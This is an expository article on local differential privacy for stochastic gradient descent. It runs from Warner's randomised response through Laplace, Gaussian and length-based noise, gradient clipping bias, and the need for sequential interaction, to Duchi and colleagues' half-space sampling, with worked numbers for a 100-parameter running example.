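# Local differential privacy in stochastic gradient descent and the cost of randomising every gradient

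## What does it mean to make each gradient private?

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model to data. It starts from some setting of the model's parameters and improves it a little at a time, using one or a few data points per step. Ordinarily, whoever runs the method sees the data. Under local differential privacy (LDP), each person randomises their contribution on their own device, and the party running the optimisation receives only the randomised version. This adds noise to every step. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all adopted local privacy for collecting user data.

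People may want a model to exist but not want its maker to know about them. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Privacy Aware Learning*, give the example of a patient who is embarrassed about using drugs but would benefit from a model that relates drug use to cancer. The patient is the participant, who holds one data point, and the learner is the party that runs the optimisation.

### The risk and the gradient step

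A loss function ℓ(x, θ) measures how badly the parameters θ do on a data point x. Here θ is a vector of d numbers, and optimisers call it the primal variable, to keep it apart from dual variables (multipliers on constraints, say, or weights on groups) that some methods adjust alongside it. The risk is the expected loss on a data point X drawn at random from the population:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(X, θ)].

The learner wants a θ, within some allowed set Θ, whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. The shortfall is the excess risk. (R without an argument will stand for the radius of Θ.)

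The learner cannot compute R(θ), because nobody hands over the whole population. The gradient ∇ℓ(X, θ), the vector of the loss's d slopes at θ, is available for one data point at a time, and averaged over random data points it equals the gradient of the risk. So the learner steps against it:

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Xₜ, θₜ)).

Here ηₜ is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point of Θ if the step has left the set. After n steps the learner usually keeps the average of the θₜ. The theory mostly assumes that the loss is convex in θ and that no gradient is longer than a known bound L.

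The running example has a model with d = 100 parameters, n = 1,000,000 participants, and a privacy parameter ε (defined below) of 1.

Sending a gradient instead of the data can still reveal the data. In logistic regression, a person with features a and a label b, equal to +1 or −1, sends the gradient −b·a / (1 + exp(b⟨a, θ⟩)). This is a multiple of a, so whoever receives it learns the person's features up to a scale factor, and the gradient itself needs protecting.

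### The definition, and a survey trick from 1965

A randomiser is a random procedure that turns a participant's private value into a message, the report Z. It satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two private values x and x′ and every set S of possible reports,

P(Z ∈ S | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S | x′).

No report is more than e^ε times as likely under one private value as under another. At ε = 0 the report carries no information about the value, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. By Bayes' rule, seeing an ε-LDP report raises or lowers an observer's odds between x and x′ by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever they knew beforehand. Duchi and his co-authors write α for ε. A relaxed version, (ε, δ)-LDP, adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

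The oldest randomiser, from Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965), predates the definition by decades. Warner wanted honest survey answers to embarrassing questions. In one version, the respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight and tells the truth or its opposite depending on where it stops. If the respondent tells the truth with probability 3/4, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so the method is ε-LDP with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. For general ε, the respondent must tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

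An interviewer guessing between two equally likely answers, x and x′, has an average error of at least 1/(1 + e^ε). To prove this, take any guessing rule and let u be its chance of error when the truth is x, and v its chance of error when the truth is x′. The rule names x′ with probability 1 − v when the truth is x′ and with probability u when the truth is x, so the definition gives 1 − v ≤ e^ε·u. By the same argument, 1 − u ≤ e^ε·v. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives the bound on the average error, (u + v)/2. At ε = ln 3 the bound is 1/4, exactly the error of an interviewer who simply believes each answer. At ε = 1 it is about 27%. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, point out that it stays above 43% for ε up to 1/4, which is close to the 50% error of a coin toss.

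The interviewer can still learn about the population. If a fraction λ of the answers are yes, then 2λ − 1/2 is an unbiased estimate of the true fraction, meaning that it is correct on average over the spinner's randomness. Doubling λ undoes the spinner's dilution but also doubles the random error. With a true fraction of one half, Warner needed about 400 respondents for a standard deviation of 0.05, while 100 honest direct answers would give the same precision. He thought the extra respondents worthwhile because direct answers are often dishonest. In one of his calculations, there are 1,000 respondents, the true fraction is 0.6, and a tenth of the "yes" group lie when asked directly. The estimate from randomised answers that are true with probability 0.7 then has only 40% of the mean squared error of the estimate from direct answers, provided that the spinner persuades everyone to follow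 the rules.

### The gradient protocol

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright turned this into a way of training models. Their protocol repeats the following exchange, once for each participant i:

1. The learner sends its current parameters θ to participant i.
2. The participant computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(Xᵢ, θ) from their own data.
3. The participant runs g through a randomiser and sends back the report Zᵢ, which must be unbiased: its average over the randomiser's coin flips is g.
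4. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step with Zᵢ in place of g.

The standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent still applies because the randomised gradient is unbiased. A gradient from a random data point is already a noisy, unbiased estimate of the risk's gradient, and randomising it only makes it noisier. The bound L limits how much two people's gradients can differ, and hence how much randomness is needed to hide the difference. The participant can either add noise to g or draw a random vector that tends to point the same way as g.

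The same authors work out a one-dimensional case that is nearly Warner's survey. To find a population's median, the learner minimises the expected value of |θ − X|. The gradient is +1 if θ lies above the participant's number and −1 if it lies below. With ε = ln 3, the participant sends +2 or −2, with the correct sign three times out of four. The average report is 2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1 times the true sign, so it is unbiased. The learner moves θ down after a +2 or up after a −2, then asks the next person about the new θ. Each person has in effect used Warner's spinner to answer one question, "is your number below this one?"

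### Why asking once protects the whole run

The learner ends up with a million reports, and each θ depends on all the reports before it. The privacy losses don't add up across reports if each person answers only once. The probability of the full sequence of reports z₁, …, zₙ is a product with one factor per participant, where the i-th factor is the probability of zᵢ given participant i's data and the earlier reports. If participant i's data changes and everyone else's stays the same, only the i-th factor changes, by a ratio of at most e^ε. Later reports depend on participant i only through zᵢ, which is the same in both versions of the product. So the whole sequence is ε-LDP, and so is anything the learner computes from it, including every intermediate θ and the final model.

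Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) state in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* that when participants choose different levels of privacy, the ε of the whole run is the largest of their ε values, not the sum. In the running example, the guarantee after a million steps is still ε = 1.

Ordinary training makes many passes over the same data, and a person who answers k times with ε-LDP reports has a total guarantee of only kε. Ten passes at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which gives little protection because e^10 is about 22,000. The alternative is to hold the total at 1 by giving each of the ten reports ε = 0.1, which in randomised response means telling the truth with probability 0.525. For a yes-or-no answer that stays the same throughout, averaging the ten reports gives about eleven times the variance of a single report at ε = 1.

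Allowing a small δ softens the sum. By the formula that *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives for "advanced composition", k uses of an ε-private mechanism satisfy the relaxed guarantee with

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

at the cost of an extra δ′. For 100 reports at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = one in a million, ε′ is about 6.3, against 10 by plain addition. For ten reports at ε = 1 the formula gives 34, worse than plain addition, so it helps only when each report is very private and there are many of them. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), found the tightest possible general bound, but repeated questions still cost something. Shi and his colleagues chose a single pass for this reason. Fresh participants are the resource that local training uses up.

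A learner can reuse data any number of times without further privacy loss if each person randomises their data point once and sends only the noisy version. *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies this setting, in which the mechanism can be chosen without knowing how the learner will use the data. However, for most loss functions, the gradient at a noisy data point is a biased estimate of the gradient at the true one.

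### Why the questions must come in sequence

A protocol is noninteractive if the learner fixes every question in advance. It is sequentially interactive if the learner asks each person once but may base the question on earlier reports, and fully interactive if the learner may also return to the same person. The gradient protocol is sequentially interactive because the learner asks participant i for their gradient at a θ computed from the first i − 1 reports.

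This dependence seems hard to avoid. A gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is evaluated, so a learner who had to choose every point in advance would need to spread them over all of Θ, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Smith, Thakurta and Upadhyay, in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning?* (2017), designed a noninteractive method for general convex losses that needs a number of people growing like (1/error)^(d+1). With d = 100 and a target error of 0.1, that is 10^101 people, before constants, while the interactive protocol needs roughly 10,000 when L and R are both 1. They also proved that any method that learns about the loss only near points fixed in advance must make exponentially many queries, even without privacy. That result did not rule out a noninteractive scheme that avoids gradients. Dagan and Feldman,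 in *Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019), then proved an exponential lower bound for noninteractive private learning itself.

Some problems can be solved well without interaction. In one dimension, as with the median, the noninteractive method of Smith and his colleagues nearly matches the interactive one. Least-squares regression needs only one round in any dimension. Its loss is quadratic, so the gradient at zero and the matrix of second derivatives determine the whole function, and participants can send noisy versions of both together.

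Interaction is hard in practice because phones go offline and a million consecutive exchanges take a long time. The learner can shorten the run by sending the same θ to a batch of people and averaging their reports. According to the analysis of Smith and his colleagues, about nε²/d rounds are enough to reach the best attainable error, up to constants. In the running example, that is 10,000 rounds of 100 people each.

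Collecting gradients from the same people more than once helps little. *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (Joseph, Mao and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert any protocol in which each person's privacy losses simply add up into one that asks each person once, with only a constant-factor increase in the number of people and the privacy loss. This result covers training for several passes and summing the ε values. Protocols with subtler accounting can do exponentially better on specially built problems, as *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves, but those problems are very different from gradient descent.

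### Whom each model asks people to trust

In central differential privacy, also called global differential privacy, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and randomises only what it releases. The randomisation ensures that changing one person's data changes the probability of any released output by at most a factor of e^ε.

Under the central model, people have to trust the holder of the data to be honest, keep out intruders and withstand legal demands. Joseph and his colleagues mention that a local protocol also relieves the analyst of subpoenas and liability for breaches. Under the local model, people need only trust the software on their own device to randomise properly. The local guarantee is stronger, because if every report is ε-LDP and each person sends one, the final model is also centrally private at the same ε. A centrally private model need not be locally private, since a central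 learner sees the raw data.

### Two senses of "robustness cost"

Randomising every gradient makes learning more fragile in two separate ways, and "robustness cost" can refer to either.

One problem, even when everyone is honest, is that training becomes slower and more sensitive to its settings. An unbiased report points in the right direction on average, but it is longer than the gradient it replaces, and most of the extra length is random. A step size that suits clean gradients can make θ swing widely when the learner applies it to reports, while a smaller one needs more steps and so more people.

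Randomising the reports also weakens security. In the median example a direct answer is +1 or −1, so one liar among n people can shift the average by at most 2/n. At ε = ln 3 the reports are +2 and −2, and the same liar can skip the spinner and shift the average by 4/n. At ε = 0.1 the reports have size 20 and the shift is 40/n. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, trace this to the scaling, because the learner has to magnify every report, including the false ones, to recover a weak signal. In the gradient protocol a false report also moves θ, which changes the question that the next participant receives.

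## How is noise added to a gradient to make it private?

The simplest randomiser sends Z = g + W, where g is the participant's gradient and W is a random vector with mean zero, so Z is an unbiased estimate of g. Noise with a spread of 10 hides the difference between gradient values of 1 and −1, but not between 1 and 1,000.

The sensitivity Δ is the largest possible distance ‖g − g′‖ between two participants' gradients at the same θ. If no gradient is longer than L, then Δ is at most 2L, the distance between two gradients of length L that point in opposite directions. If gradients can be arbitrarily long, Δ is infinite, and no finite amount of added noise satisfies LDP.

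### Keeping gradients short

For many losses, the gradient can be arbitrarily long. The squared loss ½(⟨a, θ⟩ − b)² has gradient (⟨a, θ⟩ − b)a, which grows with the person's features a and label b, and with θ. The gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than a, but this limits its length only if the features are bounded.

Clipping imposes one. The participant picks out gradients longer than a threshold C and shrinks them to length C, leaving their direction alone:

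g → g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

People who train neural networks without privacy also clip gradients, but clipping the average over a batch is usually enough (*Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, 2026). Privacy requires clipping each person's gradient separately. In the local model, the participant's device does this before adding noise, and C then replaces L.

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose the learner is estimating the mean of a number that is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest. The true mean is 1. With the squared loss, each person's gradient is θ minus their number. If C = 1 and θ is between 0 and 1, the gradients of the people at 10 are all clipped to −1, and the average clipped gradient is 0.9θ − 0.1, which is zero at θ = 1/9. More participants would make the estimate more precise, but it would still converge to 1/9.

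Clipping biases logistic regression in a similar way. If people have features of length 2 and the true model gives them a 90% chance of the label +1, then at the true θ those with that label have gradients of length 0.2. The others have gradients of length 1.8 in the opposite direction, so the two groups' gradients cancel on average. Clipping at 1 shortens only the longer gradients, so they no longer cancel and training keeps pushing θ towards overconfident predictions.

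Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent*, found that clipping gave estimates that were too high in simulated logistic regressions with true coefficients of 1, and that the error did not shrink as the sample grew. Shi and colleagues, largely the same team, found the same upward bias in both the last θ and the average of all the θ values.

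A higher clipping threshold C reduces the bias. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped gradient still leads downhill if C is large enough relative to the randomness in the gradients. According to *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), a large enough fixed threshold gives the final estimate the same limiting distribution as no clipping. But the noise has to grow in proportion to C. In an error bound from *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), which concerns the central model, doubling C with everything else fixed cuts the clipping term to a quarter and quadruples the privacy-noise term. The added noise matters more in the local model, because every report carries the full noise.

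### Down-weighting unusual data

Xie and colleagues prefer Mallows weights, which multiply a person's loss by a number that depends only on their features:

ω(a) = min(1, 2/‖a‖²).

A person whose feature vector has length 1 gets full weight, while one whose vector has length 10 gets a weight of 1/50. The weighted logistic gradient has length at most √2, so its sensitivity is at most 2√2.

In the example above, the weight for features of length 2 is one half. It halves both the short and the long gradients, so they still cancel at the true θ, which is why the simulations showed no bias with Mallows weights. This cancellation depends on the logistic model being correct. If the model is only an approximation, the best fit to the weighted population can differ from the best fit to the real one, because people with unusual features count for less.

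In linear regression, labels as well as features can be extreme, so Xie and colleagues combine feature weighting with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This limits the influence of any error to a constant c and bounds the gradient by √2·c. It amounts to clipping the prediction error, which causes no bias if the errors are symmetric around zero but can if they are skewed.

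The rest of this section assumes that every gradient has length at most L, and the running example sets L = 1.

### Laplace noise on each coordinate

The Laplace distribution with scale s has density exp(−|w|/s)/(2s) and variance 2s². A participant can add a separate draw from this distribution to each of the gradient's d coordinates.

To check the privacy of this randomiser, compare the likelihood of one report under g and under g′. In each coordinate the ratio is at most exp(|gⱼ − g′ⱼ|/s), and multiplying over the coordinates gives

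exp(Σⱼ |gⱼ − g′ⱼ| / s).

The sum in the exponent can be much larger than the Euclidean distance between the gradients. If every coordinate of g is 1/√d and g′ = −g, the distance is 2 but the sum is 2√d. For gradients of norm at most L, the sum is at most 2L√d, so the scale must be s = 2L√d/ε.

The noise on each coordinate then has variance 8L²d/ε², so the whole noise vector has expected squared length 8L²d²/ε². In the running example, the noise scale is 20 and the expected squared length is 80,000. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 100 coordinates has entries of size 0.1, and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 28.

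Duchi and colleagues studied estimating the mean of vectors of length at most 1. They proved that with Laplace noise on each coordinate, the worst-case squared error is at least the order of d²/(nε²), until the error reaches 1, however the reports are combined. The best randomisers achieve an error of order d/(nε²).

### Noise that depends only on length

Laplace noise on each coordinate treats the axes as special, although the bound on the gradient is the same in every direction. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2014), in *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD*, used noise whose density depends only on its length. They wanted to train one classifier on data from several sources with different privacy requirements, such as two hospitals with different policies, and they credit the privacy guarantee to earlier work by Duchi and others. At L = 1 the density is

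ρ(z) ∝ exp(−(ε/2)‖z‖).

For general L, ε/2 becomes ε/(2L). The privacy proof takes one line. The likelihood ratio of a report z under g and g′ is

exp((ε/2)(‖z − g′‖ − ‖z − g‖)) ≤ exp((ε/2)‖g − g′‖) ≤ e^ε,

where the first step is the triangle inequality and the second uses ‖g − g′‖ ≤ 2. Song and colleagues' classifier also has a regularisation term, which adds λθ to every gradient. It needs no noise of its own, because it is the same for everyone and cancels in the ratio.

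The length of the noise follows from geometry. A sphere of radius r in d dimensions has an area proportional to r^(d−1), so the probability density of the length is proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−εr/2). This is a Gamma distribution with mean 2d/ε and variance 4d/ε². The expected squared length is the squared mean plus the variance:

E‖W‖² = 4(d² + d)/ε².

To draw the noise, a phone picks a random direction and multiplies it by a Gamma-distributed length. In the running example, this length has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, so its expected square is 40,400. Adding Laplace noise to each coordinate gives the same privacy guarantee, but the expected squared length of the noise is about twice as large.

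A report is therefore about 200 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Averaging the reports of b people divides the expected squared noise by b, so a batch of 100 reduces it to 404.

### Gaussian noise

The relaxed guarantee, (ε, δ)-LDP, allows Gaussian noise, with an independent normal variable of variance σ² added to each coordinate of the gradient. The density of the noise vector z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)).

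For two gradients at distance D, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a report z = g + W works out to

D²/(2σ²) + ⟨W, g − g′⟩/σ².

Only the part of the Gaussian noise along the line from g to g′ affects how well the output distinguishes the two gradients, and that part has standard deviation σ in any dimension. The σ needed for a given level of privacy therefore does not depend on the dimension d, and the noise's expected squared length, dσ², grows only in proportion to d. When the true gradient is g, the logarithm of the ratio of the output's densities under g and g′ is a normal variable with mean D²/(2σ²) and variance D²/σ², where D is the distance between g and g′. Pure ε-LDP requires this logarithm never to exceed ε, and Gaussian noise cannot satisfy it because a normal variable has no upper limit.

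The classical formula for the noise level is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it adds more noise than necessary, and their statement of it covers only ε below 1. They replaced it with an exact condition. Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε·Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A computer can find the smallest σ that satisfies this by simple search.

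With Δ = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact condition gives σ ≈ 7.46 and noise with an expected squared length of about 5,570. The classical formula, which is at the edge of its range when ε = 1, gives about 9,390. Both are far below the 40,400 for Song and colleagues' randomiser. Shi and colleagues give the classical variance with ε where it should be ε². This makes no difference at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it would give only a tenth of the required variance.

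The guarantee has exceptions. When two participants' gradients are as far apart as possible and σ = 7.46, about 160 reports in a million are more than e times as likely under one gradient as under the other. This fraction is larger than δ because δ includes only the probability in excess of the e^ε bound. The exceptions are mild, since the chance of a ratio above e² is about one in ten trillion.

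Xie and colleagues state their guarantee for Gaussian noise without δ. Using a report to tell two participants apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The required noise is σ = 2L/μ, so when L = 1, σ = 7.46 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.27.

The learner may process a report after receiving it, since nothing computed from a private report weakens its privacy. Balle and Wang recommend shrinking noisy vectors towards zero when the true vector is known to be short. For a single report in the running example, the best shrinkage factor is about 0.0002 if the gradient's entries typically have size 0.1, so the result is close to zero. Multiplying every report by the same factor has the same effect as taking smaller steps. The learner gets useful information only by combining many reports.

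### Why pure privacy costs d²

Here is how the expected squared noise grows with the number of parameters, at L = 1, ε = 1 and, for the Gaussian, δ = 0.00001:

| Noise | Guarantee | d = 1 | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace on each coordinate | ε-LDP | 8 | 80,000 | 800 million |
| Density depends on length (Song and colleagues) | ε-LDP | 8 | 40,400 | 400 million |
| Gaussian, exact condition | (ε, δ)-LDP | 56 | 5,570 | 557,000 |

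The gradient's squared length is at most 1 in every column. With these settings, Gaussian noise is the shortest from d = 13 upwards.

The squared length of any additive noise with a pure ε guarantee must grow at least as fast as d². Under the definition, the noise density can fall by at most a factor of e^ε over a distance of 2L in any direction. Moving outwards from radius r to r + 2L multiplies the available volume by about (1 + 2L/r)^(d−1). As long as this factor exceeds e^ε, there is more probability farther out than nearer in. In the running example, that holds out to a radius of about 197, so the noise typically cannot be much shorter than that. The radius grows in proportion to d/ε, and the squared length in proportion to d²/ε².

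Much of this noise protects against reports that hardly ever occur. The likelihood ratio reaches e^ε only when the noise lines up with g − g′, and in 100 dimensions a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. A typical report from Song and colleagues' randomiser therefore changes an observer's odds between two opposite gradients by only about 10%, although the guarantee permits a factor of 2.7. Gaussian noise can be smaller because its guarantee lets rare reports exceed the e^ε bound, and its typical reports change the odds by roughly 30%. Half-space sampling keeps the pure guarantee and avoids the d² growth because it does not add noise from a fixed distribution to the gradient.

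### Noise on the data itself

If participants randomise their data points once instead of randomising their gradients, the learner can reuse the noisy data freely, but the gradients computed from it are usually biased. Duchi and colleagues recommended noisy gradients over noisy data for models such as logistic regression, because fitting these models generally requires the true features.

To see where the bias comes from, suppose a participant with features a sends a + W, where W is Gaussian with variance σ² per coordinate, and sends the label b unchanged. For the squared loss, the average over the noise is

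E[½(⟨a + W, θ⟩ − b)²] = ½(⟨a, θ⟩ − b)² + (σ²/2)‖θ‖².

The extra term penalises large θ by adding σ²θ to the average gradient. In the running example, with features of length at most 1, the sensitivity of the data is again 2 and σ² is about 55.7. If the features vary equally in all 100 directions, the learner would converge to a θ less than a five-thousandth of the correct size, however much data it had.

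*Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives a correction for binary classification. Averaging a function f over Gaussian noise in its input is an operation called the Weierstrass transform, and for suitable functions it equals the series

f + (σ²/2)∇²f + (σ⁴/8)∇⁴f + …,

where ∇²f is the sum of f's second derivatives and ∇⁴f applies the same operation twice. Flipping the sign of every second term, starting with the first correction, gives the inverse. The learner applies this inverse to the loss and evaluates the result at the noisy point. The noise then averages it back to the true loss, and the gradient becomes unbiased. For the squared loss the correction is just to subtract σ²θ from each gradient.

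Labels need a correction too, because participants send them by randomised response. At ε = 1 for the label, the learner computes the gradient for both possible labels, then takes 1.58 times the gradient for the reported label minus 0.58 times the gradient for the other label. At ε = ln 3 the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. Applying these weights to a count of yes answers gives Warner's estimate, 2λ − 1/2, where λ is the fraction of participants who reported yes.

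The corrected gradient is noisier than one that a participant randomises directly, because the noise enters it twice, once through the prediction error and once through the features that multiply that error. For the squared loss in the running example, with θ of length 1 and the whole privacy budget used on the features, the corrected gradient has an expected squared error of about 313,000, against 5,570 for Gaussian noise on the gradient. In return, the learner can reuse the data for other models.

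The series must also converge. It does for polynomial and exponential losses but not for the logistic loss, whose derivatives grow too quickly. If the loss qualifies and the risk is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount), the squared distance to the best θ shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Interactive methods have the same dependence on n, though the constant can grow faster with the dimension.

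The experiments used the exponential loss. On a million synthetic data points with 2 or 10 features, ordinary gradient descent on the noisy data levelled off at too high a loss, while the corrected method closely tracked training on the original data. On two US census tasks, predicting income and public health insurance from four features with ε = 2, the corrected method did slightly worse than training on the original data. Averaging the fitted models over many random draws removed the difference, so it came from variance and not bias. These tests used at most 10 features and ε of 2 or 5, which is much easier than 100 parameters at ε = 1.

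## How does sampling a gradient differ from adding noise to it?

A randomiser that adds noise draws the noise from the same distribution for every participant and adds it to the gradient g. A sampling randomiser instead draws the report from a distribution whose whole shape can depend on g, provided that the report is unbiased and ε-LDP. In the running example, sampling reduces the expected squared length of a report from about 40,400 to about 730, with the same pure ε-LDP guarantee.

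### Privacy as a game

In *Privacy Aware Learning*, Duchi and colleagues look for the best possible randomiser. They confine the gradients to a set C and the reports to a larger set D, usually a scaled-up copy of C. For example, every coordinate of a gradient might lie between −L and L, and every coordinate of a report between −M and M. The learner picks M. A larger M allows more privacy, but it also makes the reported vectors longer, and the guaranteed excess risk of stochastic gradient descent grows in proportion to their length.

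They also require the reports to be unbiased, and give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose the risk is bθ/2, with b positive and θ between −c and c, so the best choice is −c. If a biased randomiser makes the average report −b/2 instead of b/2, the learner cannot distinguish this problem from one whose risk is −bθ/2, so it moves to c, the worst point, however many people take part.

Within these limits, the choice of randomiser is modelled as a game over mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the gradient, on average, from seeing the report. An adversary chooses the distribution of the gradients to maximise the mutual information, and the participants choose the randomiser to minimise it.

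The game has a known solution for boxes and for certain other shapes whose corners are all alike. The best randomiser is unique and sends only corners of D. If the gradient is a corner of C, the randomiser spreads the probability over the corners of D as evenly as unbiasedness allows. Otherwise, the participant first picks a corner of C at random, with probabilities that make the average pick equal the gradient, and then treats that corner as the gradient. The adversary's best reply is to make all the corners of C equally likely.

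For the box, the solution treats each coordinate separately:

P(Zⱼ = M) = ½ + gⱼ/(2M),  P(Zⱼ = −M) = ½ − gⱼ/(2M).

The average of Zⱼ is M times the difference between these probabilities, which is gⱼ. This is Warner's randomised response applied to every coordinate, where M sets the probability of a truthful answer. The mutual information is at most dL²/M² nats for any distribution of the gradients (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When M is much larger than L, the exact worst case is close to half this bound.

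The solution is different when L bounds the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The corners of the set of allowed gradients are then the vectors with a single non-zero entry, L or −L, so a report consists of one coordinate and one sign. With d = 100 and M = 10L, a participant whose gradient is L in one coordinate and zero elsewhere sends that coordinate with the right sign 10% of the time and with the wrong sign 0.02% of the time. Each of the other 198 possible reports has a probability of about 0.45%.

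### Why information was not enough

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when some reports cause large losses of privacy. Duchi and colleagues acknowledged its known deficiencies as a measure of privacy. They made the requirement stricter by asking that mutual information be small for every distribution of the data, but it still averages over reports.

For the box with d = 100 and M = 10L, a coordinate equal to L becomes 10L with probability 0.55 and −10L with probability 0.45. The mutual information is at most about 0.5 nats, which is small compared with the 100 bits in a random corner of the box. But if an observer already knows that the gradient is one of two opposite corners, a typical report, which matches the true corner in 55 coordinates and the other in 45, multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7. A report that matched in all 100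 coordinates would multiply the odds by about 500 million. Such a report would almost never occur, but ε-LDP covers every possible report, so this randomiser has an ε of about 20. Reducing ε to 1 while still randomising each coordinate separately would require M = 200L.

The paper therefore solves a second version of the problem, based on differential privacy. For given sets C and D, it finds the smallest ε that any unbiased randomiser can achieve, then chooses the randomiser with the smallest worst-case mutual information among those that achieve it.

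For the box, the solution gives the corners of D only two probabilities, the higher one for corners that agree with the gradient in enough coordinates and the lower one for the rest. To see why, suppose the gradient is itself a corner. By symmetry, a limit on how much one report's probability can vary between gradients also limits how much the probabilities of different reports can vary for one gradient. Within this limit, the randomiser should make the average report point towards the gradient as strongly as possible, so that M can be small. It does this by giving the highest allowed probability to every corner on the gradient's side of some threshold and the lowest to the rest, because an intermediate probability would not use the full range this limit allows.

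To send a report, the participant flips a biased coin to choose one of the two groups, then picks a corner from that group at random. All the coordinates of the report depend on the same coin, so the participant uses ε once rather than a hundred times.

### Half-space sampling

The running example limits the length of the gradient, so the set C is a ball. A ball has no corners, and the theorem about the game does not apply to it. But the two-level idea carries over. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, introduced a randomiser for the ball that uses it, and Duchi and colleagues restated it in *Minimax Optimal Procedures*. A participant with gradient g, of length at most L, follows three steps:

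1. Round the gradient to length L. Keep its direction with probability ½ + ‖g‖/(2L), and reverse it otherwise.
2. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).
3. On heads, draw a point uniformly from the half of the sphere of radius B that faces the rounded gradient. On tails, draw it from the opposite half. Send that point.

If g is zero, step 1 can use any direction. Drawing the point takes little computation. The phone generates d independent normal random numbers, rescales the resulting vector to length B, and reverses it if it lies in the wrong half.

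In two dimensions with ε = ln 3, the radius B is π times L. Suppose L = 1 and the gradient points straight up with length 1. Three times out of four, the report is a random point on the upper half of a circle of radius π, where the average height is 2. Otherwise it is a random point on the lower half, where the average height is −2. The average report has height ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 and no sideways component, so it equals the gradient.

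The proof of privacy needs only the fact that the two halves have equal areas. Let A be the area of the sphere. Given the rounded gradient, the probability density of a report is 2e^ε/((1 + e^ε)A) in the half facing the gradient and 2/((1 + e^ε)A) in the other half. Changing the rounded gradient moves the boundary between the halves, so a given report may switch from one density to the other, which changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε. Rounding only mixes the two densities, and any mixture lies between them, so the same bound holds for the original gradients.

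Short gradients get more protection than the guarantee requires. At ε = 1, a gradient of length L produces a report in the half of the sphere it points towards 73% of the time, and a gradient of length 0.1L does so only 52% of the time. Every report has length B, even when a participant's gradient is zero, so its length reveals nothing about the length of the gradient.

### How long the reports must be

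The radius B has to make the average report equal the gradient. Let h be the average height of a random point on the upper half of a sphere of radius 1. By symmetry, the sideways components average to zero. Given a rounded gradient pointing up, the average report therefore points up too, and its length is

B·h·(e^ε/(1 + e^ε) − 1/(1 + e^ε)) = B·h·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

This must equal L, so B = (L/h)·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). The average over the rounding in step 1 then gives g.

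Duchi and colleagues find h by integrating over slices of the sphere. There is a shortcut that uses a vector G of d independent standard normal numbers. Its direction is uniform on the sphere and independent of its length, so the average size of its first coordinate is h times its average length. The average size of a standard normal number is √(2/π), and the average length of G is √2·Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Dividing the first by the second gives h, and

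B = L · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √π · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2).

In one dimension the gamma-function term cancels √π, leaving B = 2L at ε = ln 3. This gives the reports of +2 and −2 in the median example, so half-space sampling extends randomised response to many dimensions.

In high dimensions, √π·Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) is close to 1.25√d. It grows with d because most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator, whichever direction is up, so a random point in the upper half is usually only slightly above the equator. When d = 100, its average height is 8% of the radius. For small ε, the factor (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) is close to 2/ε, so B is about 2.5L√d/ε. Duchi and colleagues prove that B is at most 4L√d/ε for every ε up to 1.

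In the running example the two factors are 2.16 and 12.5, so B is about 27L and B² is about 730L². The second factor does not depend on ε, so with 100 parameters every report is at least 12.5L long, no matter how weak the privacy is. Later randomisers such as PrivUnit avoid this by drawing from a smaller cap of the sphere when ε is large.

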